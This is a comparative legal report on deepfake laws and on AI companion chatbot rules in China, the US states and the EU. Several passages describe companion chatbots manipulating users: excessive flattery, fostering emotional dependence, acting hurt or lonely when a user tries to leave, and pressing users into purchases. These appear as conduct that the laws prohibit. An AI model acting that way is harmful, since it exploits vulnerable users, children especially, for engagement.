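| Place | Making a sexual deepfake of an adult | Publishing it | Platform's deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal law | Not a crime under the TAKE IT DOWN Act | Crime, if the Act's conditions apply | 48 hours after a valid notice |
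| Italy | The EU ban covers professional users | Crime, if it can mislead people and causes unjust harm | No fixed number of hours |
| England and Wales | Crime | Crime | 48 hours |
| China | Illegal if obscene | Illegal if obscene; otherwise it may breach privacy or likeness rights | Immediately, for content the law prohibits |

The same provisions prohibit using deep synthesis to produce fake news, endanger national security or harm the nation's image. The April draft's content bans would apply similar limits to digital humans. Some of these limits resemble laws in many Western countries against using a false story to commit fraud or cause a dangerous panic. But a ban on harming the nation's image could cover a true report or an honest opinion, and no American court would uphold it in that form. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court even struck down a law against lying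 about military medals, because a statement does not lose constitutional protection just for being false.

### A satirical video of a national leader

Suppose a comedian posts an AI video in which the country's leader sings about selling the national railway to pay for a palace. The face and voice are realistic, but a caption labels it as satire, and nobody could take the song seriously.

The video is lawful in the United States. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a crude parody of a famous preacher because readers could not reasonably take it as fact. For the same reason, Minnesota's election law would not apply. Italy's deepfake offence covers only material that can mislead people, so it should not apply either. EU rules on deepfake disclosure would require only a notice that does not spoil the joke.

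Chinese authorities could punish the comedian despite the caption. They can treat ridicule of the leader as harmful to the nation's image or to public order, and neither ground requires anyone to believe the video. Chinese censors have removed even comparisons between Xi Jinping and Winnie-the-Pooh. A platform would probably delete the song long before a court considered it, and many Chinese AI services would refuse to generate it.

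Suppose the comedian drops the caption and the song, and the leader instead sits at a desk two weeks before an election and calmly announces the sale of the railway. Minnesota could prosecute if the leader was a candidate and the comedian meant to influence the vote, though a court might have to decide whether the law is constitutional. Europe is less tolerant of this version. In 2024 a Berlin court ordered an activist group to stop spreading a realistic fake address in which Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a move to ban a political party. Italian prosecutors can also act without a complaint when a deepfake targets a public authority because of its functions. China would treat the announcement as fake news as well as political content, so it could punish either version.

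In July 2025 the American comedy series *South Park* showed a realistic AI-made President Trump walking naked through a desert. Despite the nudity, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal offence would probably not cover the scene, because it comments on a matter of public concern and viewers can tell that it is fake. But a platform that received a notice about a copy might still remove it, because the Act's removal duty has no exception for matters of public concern.

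EU law could be stricter. The recitals to the nudification ban exclude cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, but a realistic body still counts as realistic in an absurd setting. A European studio that used AI to depict a politician realistically in the nude could therefore break the ban, which has no express exception for satire. The European Commission could address this in its guidelines on the ban, and is taking comments on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

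## What must AI companion services in China do?

The Companion Measures, in force since 15 July 2026, differ from the rules on labels and likenesses by regulating how a service treats its users over weeks and months. A Legal Daily column, Chen Zihan's *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026), explains that regulators have to examine a product's design and goals as well as its individual messages, because messages that are each lawful can together manipulate the user.

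### Official reasons and the 2025 survey

The CAC's stated reasons for the Measures, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即* (2026), include harm to minors, threats to users' lives, information security and ethical bias. It also sees potential for these services to look after children and keep older people company, and the Measures encourage both uses.

State media support the concern about children with a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that over 60% had used AI and more than 20% "only wanted to chat with AI" and not with real people. Dong Bihui's Zhejiang Daily commentary, *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (2026), explains that the second answer was about what pupils want when something is troubling them, which Xinhua doesn't mention. The answer is still worrying,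 but it doesn't mean that a fifth of children have lost interest in human company.

Dong Bihui also cites a Wenzhou hospital team's survey of more than 40,000 schoolchildren, which found that about 13% used AI so much that it disrupted their daily lives. Both surveys cover AI in general, including homework tools that the Measures mostly exempt. The percentages also don't show whether using chatbots makes children withdraw or whether children who are already withdrawn use them more.

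### When is emotional interaction "sustained"?

段 and colleagues consider "sustained" the key word in the Measures' definition of a companion service. The Measures cover long-term companionship but not a single chat with a sympathetic customer service bot. They set no minimum number of days or messages for an interaction to count as sustained.

A service's memory can help show whether it offers sustained emotional interaction. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said in Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) that long-term memory and a fixed role can produce such interaction because users begin to feel they are talking to a real person. In China News Weekly's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026), a user named Li Ziyi said she once told her virtual partner that she loved crayfish, and a week later it suggested crayfish for lunch. She doubted that a living person would have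 remembered.

The exemption for work assistants and similar tools depends on the same word. Zhang Ying (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, interprets the test as whether the core service aims to build and maintain an emotional relationship. On that reading, a general chatbot could stay exempt even if a lonely user confided in it every night. Zhang Ying sees this as a weakness and cites a review of 71 news articles that described 36 mental health crises linked to generative AI chatbots, including suicides. The news reports don't measure how common such crises are, but they show that the danger extends beyond products sold as companions.

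The wording of Article 2 supports a broader reading, because the exemption depends on what the service involves and doesn't mention its core purpose. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, takes a similar view in Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026). Zhang says a work tool breaks the rules if it quietly adds "emotional memory" and gradually becomes a companion. A company should therefore check how people use its assistant, regardless of how it is advertised.

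Lawyers also disagree about whether the Measures apply to foreign companies. The Measures cover services to the public in China but don't mention providers abroad. Latham & Watkins think the Measures probably don't apply to such providers, since the generative AI measures expressly mention them. 贾 and 龙 thought similar wording in the December draft could cover services supplied from outside the country.

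### Flattery, dependence and manipulation

Article 8 prohibits services from excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. It is unclear whether these are separate offences. The Japanese translation by シティユーワ法律事務所 links them, so that the excessive catering causes the dependence and the user's relationships suffer. On that reading, a regulator would have to show damage to a relationship. A widower with no friends or family left might get no protection, although he may be especially likely to become dependent.

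Article 10 partly closes this gap by barring providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A regulator could look for such a goal in internal documents, such as a bonus plan that rewards the team that keeps users on the service longest. Without such evidence, the regulator would struggle to distinguish a companion that people enjoy from one designed to hook them.

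Emotional manipulation is unlawful if it leads users into unreasonable decisions that harm their legitimate interests. A virtual girlfriend who threatened to leave unless the user bought her an expensive gift would be a clear case. In tests last spring, Southern Metropolis Daily reporters found apps that charged users to unlock intimate storylines. That practice is less clearly unlawful, because a price alone puts no emotional pressure on the user.

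Companions also may not encourage or glorify suicide, verbally abuse users or coax secrets out of them. Their private conversations with users are subject to much the same political limits as public posts in China. A companion may not promote "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for challenging its official history, and its training data must conform to "socialist core values".

### From registration to exit

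Every user must register, giving their age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. The provider must then make clear that the user is dealing with AI, not a person.

After every two hours of continuous use, the service must remind the user to watch the time, either in the conversation or in a pop-up. This rule covers everyone, because the full text states it in a separate sentence from the rule on users who seem addicted. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* and Latham & Watkins both describe it as applying to users who seem addicted. An adult can dismiss the reminder and keep using the service, because the Measures set no maximum time for adults.

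If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must give a different reminder, using a pop-up or something equally prominent to tell them that AI is generating the replies. For instance, a user who says that nobody else matters to them any more could get this reminder after 20 minutes.

If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must produce calming messages and encourage them to seek help. If the user clearly says they will harm themselves, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must intervene, for example by offering assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The rule on financial losses could help someone who tells their companion they have just sent their savings to a stranger.

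Contacting a relative can also endanger the user. Suppose a woman says she wants to die because her husband beats her, and he is her emergency contact. The Measures make no exception for this case. Providers should at least let users name several contacts and exclude one who appears to be causing the danger.

People tell AI companions about their illnesses, debts and sex lives, which makes the chats valuable for training. Providers need a user's separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information in those chats. 段 and colleagues expect that companies will have to change the common opt-out system, in which they use the data unless the user objects. The rule doesn't clearly cover harmless small talk, but separating it from sensitive information may cost companies more than asking for consent to use everything.

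Providers must also let users copy and delete their chat histories, and generally need users' explicit consent to share those histories with third parties. The service must stop promptly when a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword, so a companion that says "don't go yet" and keeps talking would break the rule.

Providers must carry out a security assessment when they launch a companion service, add a companion feature, or reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Even a small start-up therefore needs one. The assessment covers crisis handling, training data, complaints, and users' ages and hours of use. Providers must submit a report of it to the provincial CAC office, and app stores must check that it has been done before they list the app.

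### Minors in the two Chinese texts

Under Article 14 of the Companion Measures, providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, a virtual relative or another "virtual intimate relationship". Parents can't waive this ban. Minors may use other companions, but those under 14 need a parent or guardian's consent.

The April draft contains a similar ban on digital humans acting as virtual partners or relatives. It would also cover a case that the Companion Measures miss, in which a human performer in a motion-capture suit plays a teenager's virtual boyfriend. The figure is a digital human even if no AI is involved.

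Neither ban makes clear whether a 15-year-old may have a virtual best friend, who would be emotionally close but neither a partner nor a relative. Some companies have been cautious. When Southern Metropolis Daily tested the companion app MoMood on 14 July, users under 18 had to enter a guardian's details and could choose only English practice or help with their mood.

The Companion Measures also require a minors' mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. If a provider identifies a user as a minor, it must switch them to this mode or take other measures allowed by national rules. It must also give them a way to challenge the decision.

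The protection depends on recognising children. Some apps the newspaper tested last spring let users skip youth mode with one tap. One of them, EchoMe, later prepared a version that sends self-declared minors to youth mode and makes adults verify their real names. This is much stricter, but a woman who wants a virtual boyfriend must now link her legal identity to some of her most private conversations. A teenager with a parent's identity details might still pass as an adult.

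### Older users

Article 15 requires providers to guide older people in healthy use, show risk warnings prominently and respond promptly to questions and requests for help. It doesn't prohibit providers from offering them virtual partners or relatives. A widow may therefore talk to a simulation of her late husband, although the family's rights in his likeness still apply.

It makes sense to treat older users differently from minors, since old age alone doesn't make someone unable to choose a companion. But "guidance" is vague, and a company could try to satisfy the requirement with a page of advice that users don't read. The duty to intervene in a major financial loss is probably more useful for users at risk of fraud.

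### What changed after the December draft

The regulators rewrote several important duties between December 2025 and April 2026. The table compares the CAC's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）* (2025) with the final text.

| Subject | December draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction; no exempt services listed | Sustained emotional interaction; customer service, work tools and others exempt |
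| Minors | Guardian's consent for any emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives under 18; guardian's consent for other companions only under 14 |
| Older users | No simulation of their relatives or other people with specific ties to them | Guidance, warnings and help; no such ban |
| Stated plan for suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation; the provider contacts the guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes and contacts them; no express human takeover |
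| Two hours of continuous use | A reminder to pause | A reminder to watch the time |
| Training on chats | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent for sensitive personal information in that data |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the burden of the draft depended heavily on whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final wording addresses this concern by narrowing the scope, which makes it easier for ordinary business tools to stay outside the rules.

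The changes tighten the rules for minors on virtual romance and loosen them on other companions. Under the draft, a 16-year-old could have had a virtual boyfriend with a parent's permission. Now she can't have one, but she can use other companions without permission. The regulators may have concluded that parental consent was too weak a safeguard for romance and unnecessary for an encouraging study partner.

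Dropping the ban on simulated relatives for older people fits the policy of encouraging AI companionship in old age. Cost and privacy may explain why the regulators also dropped human takeover, since a large service would have needed staff to read intimate conversations and respond at any hour. Losing human takeover is the most worrying change, because the final text doesn't guarantee that a suicidal user will hear from a trained person. The "necessary measures" it requires could still include contact with a trained person, and the regulators should say when they do.

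### The withdrawals of summer 2026

Three large Chinese AI assistants lost their character features around the time the Measures took effect. Tencent closed Yuanbao's on 30 June. Alibaba began closing Qwen's on 10 July and finished on 15 July, the day ByteDance closed Doubao's.

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) describes these features as customisable characters for role-play, language practice and writing. Chen reports in *Are we human?* (2026) that users could give a character a fixed personality and tone and use it as an assistant, tutor or companion. The companies called these characters "agents", although that word usually describes software that carries out tasks such as booking a trip.

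The Measures didn't require a total closure, because adults may still have virtual partners and a character that only corrects someone's French is exempt. Doubao's notice attributed the decision to "product function adjustments" and didn't mention the law.

Zhang Linghan says the platforms had too many user-made characters to check each one, so closing off access was safer. A content safety specialist told Southern Metropolis Daily that the companies hadn't finished their new security assessments. These explanations fit together, since a company can hardly assess a feature without knowing what its users have built.

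Money probably mattered too. Wang Zhiyuan's *拿什么养活AI 伴侣？* (2026) argues that companions earn too little to justify the cost of compliance. It reports that the Chinese AI company MiniMax earns $5 per paying user from its companion apps, compared with $56 from its productivity tool Hailuo. The article also says that removing the characters hardly affected Doubao's user numbers, but it was published nine days before the feature closed, so that claim needs to be checked against later evidence.

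ByteDance stayed in the companion business by directing Doubao users to Maoxiang, a separate app where they could create new characters. An AI compliance researcher told Southern Metropolis Daily that this may be a way to isolate risk. If a regulator suspends a companion app, the company's main assistant can keep running.

### What users lost

Many people mourned the closures. A user named Cheng Lu told China News Weekly that she cried when she saw Doubao's notice. She had begun talking to a character from a television drama during a bad period, when people around her dismissed her troubles as self-pity. Yang Shuming had used Doubao to recreate the voice and personality of her boyfriend, who died in a car accident in late June. Four days after she finished, she learned that the feature would close and felt that she was losing him again.

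ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes another woman who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026) reports many complaints on social media. The companies closed the features, although Fortune's headline says Beijing deleted the companions overnight. Doubao gave 12 days' notice and kept old conversations available until 15 October. Qwen's users lost access to their histories when the service ended.

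Saving a conversation doesn't preserve the companion, because another app may use a different model and won't necessarily reproduce the same personality. The Measures require advance notice of a closure where possible but set no minimum period, a strange omission in rules written to protect emotionally dependent people. Requiring large services to give a few months' notice would let users adjust and cost much less than most of the other duties.

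The Measures contain no rule on refunds, so customers who lose access to something they paid for have to rely on their contract and general consumer law. On 15 July, Beijing News' *告别“赛博恋人”？* (2026) found 344 complaints about AI agents on a consumer complaints website. One self-described minor had paid to unlock a custom companion, which the app then restricted without notice.

Sixth Tone reports that many former Doubao and Qwen users moved to several other chatbots after the withdrawals, and that these services began to require identity checks. The closures may therefore have moved some people to services with better age controls, but others to smaller companies with fewer moderators.

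### Enforcement since July

Local regulators began acting before the Measures took effect. After Southern Metropolis Daily's investigation in May, the internet regulator in a Hangzhou district had EchoMe removed from app stores, and the app hadn't returned by 21 July. MoMood suspended its service on 21 May to make changes. The technology commentator Tian Feng says regulators in Shanghai have removed 14,000 illegal AI characters in a special campaign.

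Compliance was patchy at first. Reporters who rechecked an app called 喵呜小手机 from 15 July found that it had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including a 16-year-old girl. On 20 July the CAC publicised a four-month campaign to protect minors online. Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026) reports that the campaign's first phase targeted AI characters that produce suggestive content, among other problems. In the second phase, officials were to inspect minors' modes, including the checks on entering and leaving them.

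Most of this action concerns sexual content and age checks, which an inspector can test in an afternoon. Dependence develops over months in private conversations, so officials have much less evidence of it. They may therefore enforce the Measures' most original bans, those concerning dependence, last.

### Vague thresholds and crude categories

Zhang Linghan considers the lack of clear thresholds the biggest practical difficulty. The rules don't quantify when a service is inducing addiction or when a user's distress requires human intervention. Providers risk intervening too late to help someone in danger, or so early that they alert a user's family to an ordinary bad mood.

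Official examples would help more than a fixed number of hours, because three hours of conversation may be harmless for one person and a warning sign for another. The CAC could describe conversations that do and don't require a call to an emergency contact, and list design features it regards as inducing dependence. Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, has also called for supporting standards, according to Economic Information Daily's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026).

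Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Legal Daily for *“机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026) that companion robots still need more detailed standards and liability rules. Zhang wants cameras and microphones to be easy to switch off, and would bar makers from advertising that a robot can replace family affection or cure loneliness.

Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) give the fullest academic criticism in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They find the key concepts poorly defined, the position of the regulated parties unclear and the test for vulnerable users too simple. They propose a general definition with a list of examples, and separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Separate duties would help where one company supplies the model and another builds the companion. They also want risks assessed in advance, which Article 22 already partly covers by requiring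 an assessment at launch.

Dong and Wang's best point is that protections for vulnerable users should take mental state into account as well as age. The Measures single out the young and the old, so a healthy 70-year-old gets special warnings while a severely depressed man of 30 doesn't. The duty to respond to extreme emotions already gives the younger man some protection, but only once he shows signs of crisis.

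Adult users could choose extra protection, such as a daily time limit, a less affectionate character or an earlier alert to a friend. The Measures already require similar controls for minors, and offering them to adults would not require a diagnosis. Screening everyone's mental health at registration would be a poor remedy, because companies would collect medical information from millions of people who need no help.

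## What must AI companion services in the United States and Europe do?

In the United States, the first state laws on AI companions require companies to tell users they are talking to AI and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Laws that take effect in 2027 go further for minors and restrict romance, flattery and emotional dependence. The EU has no specific law on companions, so its regulators rely on general rules about manipulation, disclosure and personal data.

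### New York's companion law

New York's law has been in force since 5 November 2025. Governor Hochul sent AI companies an open letter to remind them of it, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

Section 1700 of New York's General Business Law defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship, whether romantic or platonic. To meet this definition, the system must remember earlier conversations or preferences, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

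The definition joins these features with "and", so a service apparently needs all of them to be covered. A chatbot that flirts with users but remembers nothing the next day would probably fall outside the law. Although few people would pay for a companion that forgets them, a company could avoid the law by removing one feature.

The law excludes systems that a business uses solely for customer service or internal purposes. It also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A general assistant could qualify for this exclusion even if many people treat it as a friend, because the exclusion depends on what the company designed and marketed it to do.

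A companion service has two duties. Under Section 1702, it must tell users clearly, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. It must do so at the beginning of an interaction, though this opening notice is required only once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The duty is the same for adults and children.

The other duty, in Section 1701, is to have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts and self-harm. When the system detects them, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. Self-harm includes deliberate injury without a wish to die, so a teenager who writes about cutting herself should get the referral even if she says she wants to live. Nobody has to contact her family or join the conversation.

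New York's first AI companion law has no rules on sexual content, flattery or age. A 14-year-old there can legally have a virtual boyfriend if the service repeatedly tells them that the companion is not human. A second law will change this on 1 January 2027.

### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) concludes that many general-purpose language models will fall under the law, whatever their makers intended.

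The exclusions are narrow. One covers bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. Another covers video game characters that can talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. An innkeeper in a fantasy game would not be exempt if it could also discuss a player's troubles at home. Smart speakers are exempt if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

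For adults, the operator must disclose that the companion is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for a human. An app called "My AI Girlfriend" might not need any further notice. The operator does not have to give adults periodic reminders, but it must tell users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

The self-harm rule goes a little further than New York's. The operator must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users to crisis services, and must publish details of the protocol online.

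SB 243 was also the first of these laws with protections specifically for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. If the operator knows that a user is under 18, it must disclose that the companion is AI, then repeat this and suggest a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A text-only erotic story with no such instruction would not clearly break this rule.

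The word "knows" weakens these protections, because a company that never asks users their age may never know it. Another California law requires app stores to provide age information, and ZwillGen expects this to become one of the main ways companies learn users' ages.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must describe their protocols and give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The referral figures will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean that users are in more distress, that detection has improved, or that the service has more users. The statute limits the report to the listed items, which do not include the total number of users.

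### How many states now have such laws?

Fifteen US states have passed at least 18 chatbot laws. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed 16 in late August, and California and New York have each added one since. Five of the 18 date from 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), which leaves 13 from 2026. Support is bipartisan. Democrats introduced 53% of the chatbot bills that the organisation tracked, and Republicans introduced 46%.

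*Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) finds that the 2026 state laws are more alike than different, and that they usually combine disclosure, safety measures and protections for minors. Their differences still matter to a company that operates nationwide. *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (MultiState, 2026) reports that Colorado, Iowa and Rhode Island require reminders every three hours for everyone, as New York does. Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require them only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require them every hour for minors and every three hours for adults.

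Connecticut and Rhode Island extend crisis protocols to users who threaten violence against others, while Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders.

Some states have passed narrower laws that prohibit specific chatbot conduct, whether or not the service counts as a companion. Since July 2026, Tennessee has prohibited AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). New Hampshire added chatbots to its child endangerment law, which, according to the ABA Journal, prohibits them from encouraging a child to engage in sexually explicit conduct, take illegal drugs, self-harm or commit violence.

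Not every bill succeeded. Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed one in June.

### Romance and manipulation in Washington and Oregon

The laws closest to China's ban on virtual partners for minors restrict how a companion may behave. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington as early examples of 2026 laws, and reports that some of the new rules require preventing chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children.

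Washington's HB 2225 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when they know a user is a minor or aim the service at minors. These techniques include imitating a romantic partner, praising excessively to create attachment, and encouraging a child to keep things from parents. A companion also may not act lonely or abandoned when a child tries to leave.

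Oregon's SB 1546 deals with similar tactics, including messages of distress when a minor wants to stop and rewards meant to increase use.

China prohibits a type of service, while Washington regulates specific techniques. Suppose a 15-year-old uses a study companion that gradually starts calling her "darling" and acts hurt when she logs off. Washington's law clearly covers both behaviors. In China, calling her "darling" might make the service a "virtual intimate relationship", but acting hurt would fall under the vaguer rule against inducing dependence. Washington's list is therefore a more precise guide for designers on what to avoid. But an operator that took reasonable measures would not necessarily break Washington's law if one conversation still turned romantic, whereas China's ban has no such qualification.

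### California's Adam's Law

California's legislature returned to the subject within a year. Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes that bill as complementary to SB 243. On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, which OpenAI supported. Its short title, Adam's Law, refers to Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

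The full text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but sets far more detailed duties, most of which start on 1 July 2027. Before launching or substantially changing a chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and take reasonable measures against them. An operator that admits children must publish a child safety policy. Independent auditors will check the operator's compliance.

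By default, a child may use the service for no more than one hour per session and two hours a day. The operator must switch off push notifications and the companion's long-term memory, although users aged 16 and 17 may continue saved conversations under certain conditions. Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these settings.

The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have feelings, using disproportionate flattery or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. For example, the companion may comfort a boy whose dog has died, but should not tell him that it understands him better than anyone else and that he should come back whenever he feels sad. It also may not present a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. Parents can't waive these limits.

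Under California's new chatbot law, when a child is in credible and imminent danger, the operator must either notify a parent whose account is linked or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law lets them offer the crisis line instead. The operator need not notify a parent if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm. China's Companion Measures have no such exception.

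If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

Adam's Law requires an operator to determine each user's age by an approved method or treat every user as a child, so an operator can't avoid these duties by not knowing users' ages. If it treats everyone as a child, an adult would have to show that she isn't a minor before chatting for more than an hour.

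California's companion laws appear to leave minors without two specific protections in the first half of 2027: three-hour reminders and limits on sexual content. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's clause on minors, and Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the replacement rules on chatbot behaviour start six months later. A careful company would keep its existing safeguards in place during the gap.

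### New York's twelve "unsafe" features

On 28 October 2026, Hochul signed a law that goes further still. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that this leaves companies little time to prepare.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any generative AI system that can hold a conversation over several exchanges, including companions without memory. It exempts customer service bots and research or productivity tools only if they can't respond on other topics, so a general assistant that helps with chemistry homework but will also discuss a breakup is not exempt.

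The law lists twelve kinds of feature that operators may not provide to minors. A chatbot must not suggest that it is human, is alive or has human emotions, and it must not imply a personal relationship with the user. It must not flatter, offer "personal opinions" or ask uninvited questions about the user's feelings. The list also bans sexual content, encouragement of self-harm or secrecy, and attempts to increase engagement at the expense of safety. The attorney general can add to the list by regulation.

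New York's ban is stricter than China's in several respects. It covers any personal relationship, so a virtual best friend for a 15-year-old is unlawful there, while its status in China is unclear. The ban also prevents the chatbot from acting as a professional or an authority figure, so "I'm your Spanish teacher" could be unlawful.

*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Jim Steyer of the campaign group Common Sense Media, who calls the law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country." Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum warns that several of its categories are broad or undefined, and asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

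Gluck's concern is justified. The text literally prohibits a general chatbot from speaking as a human character, even when a pupil asks it to answer questions as Abraham Lincoln. If a girl writes that she can't face school tomorrow, it might be good to ask whether somebody is hurting her, but a nervous company could leave that out because it regards it as an uninvited question about her emotions.

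New York's memory rule creates a more serious problem. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's health, well-being or personal life that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This would stop a companion from exploiting old confidences. But if a boy wrote on Monday that he had stopped eating, the chatbot apparently couldn't take that into account on Tuesday, even to suggest that he see a doctor. California's restriction expressly exempts information needed for a child's safety. New York's attorney general should clarify by regulation whether a similar exception applies, and the legislature should add one if the text doesn't allow it.

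### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on AI companions. Its strictest proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18. As introduced, the bill defines a companion as a chatbot designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication, so the ban would cover much more than romantic chatbots.

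The GUARD Act would also require every chatbot user to have an account and verify their age, and a typed date of birth would not be enough. This would apply even to adults who use chatbots only for tasks such as spreadsheets, rather than for companionship. Chatbots would have to disclose that they are not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes.

Three less drastic bills had advanced by late August, according to Gluck and Fryc. The House had passed the KIDS Act, which includes reminders every three hours that a chatbot isn't human. Senate committees had approved Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act and Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act. Like the GUARD Act, all three will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

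A complete ban is simple to understand and doesn't require a company to distinguish friendliness from flattery. But it would deprive teenagers of companions that help them practise a language or a difficult conversation. The Chinese Measures and Adam's Law both allow such uses, and the case for banning them depends on how much harm ordinary companions do.

### Could the AI Act's bans apply?

The AI Act doesn't mention companion chatbots, but two of its prohibitions, in force since February 2025, could apply to them. One of them, Article 5(1)(a), covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause,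 significant harm.

A companion chatbot that tells a departing user, "Please don't go, I'll be all alone," could be manipulative, but there is no significant harm if the user merely stays another 20 minutes. The case would be much stronger if months of such pressure led a depressed man to stop seeing his family and abandon his treatment. Under the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate over time. A regulator would still need to connect the chatbot's behaviour with the man's decisions, and most of the evidence would be in private conversations.

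Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but the regulator doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique, which makes it more useful for protecting children. It could cover a companion that learns which remarks make a 12-year-old anxious and uses them to keep her online. Loneliness is not listed, so a lonely but otherwise healthy adult would generally have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

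The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices discuss companion apps that use human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent. The guidelines aren't binding, but they make it harder for a company to argue that the bans on these practices weren't meant to cover companion apps.

Neither ban prohibits virtual romance for minors as such. China can act against a company for offering a 16-year-old a virtual girlfriend, whereas a European authority would have to show that the virtual girlfriend distorted his behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. The European approach gives companies more freedom to offer harmless products, but an authority may be able to prove its case only after someone has been harmed.

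Article 50's duty to disclose that a user is talking to AI also applies to companions. It doesn't require reminders at fixed intervals or a referral to crisis services.

### Italy's case against Replika

The clearest European action against a companion service came under data protection law. Replika, an American app made by Luka, lets users create a virtual friend or partner. In February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people.

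The app asked new users for a name, email address and gender, but had no working age check. Luka said it excluded minors, yet the app let people continue even after they indicated they were under 18.

In April 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not identified a valid legal basis for using personal data, had given users an inadequate privacy notice and had no age checks when the case began. It opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained the underlying model. 段 and colleagues regard the fine as a sign that European regulators are becoming stricter with emotional AI.

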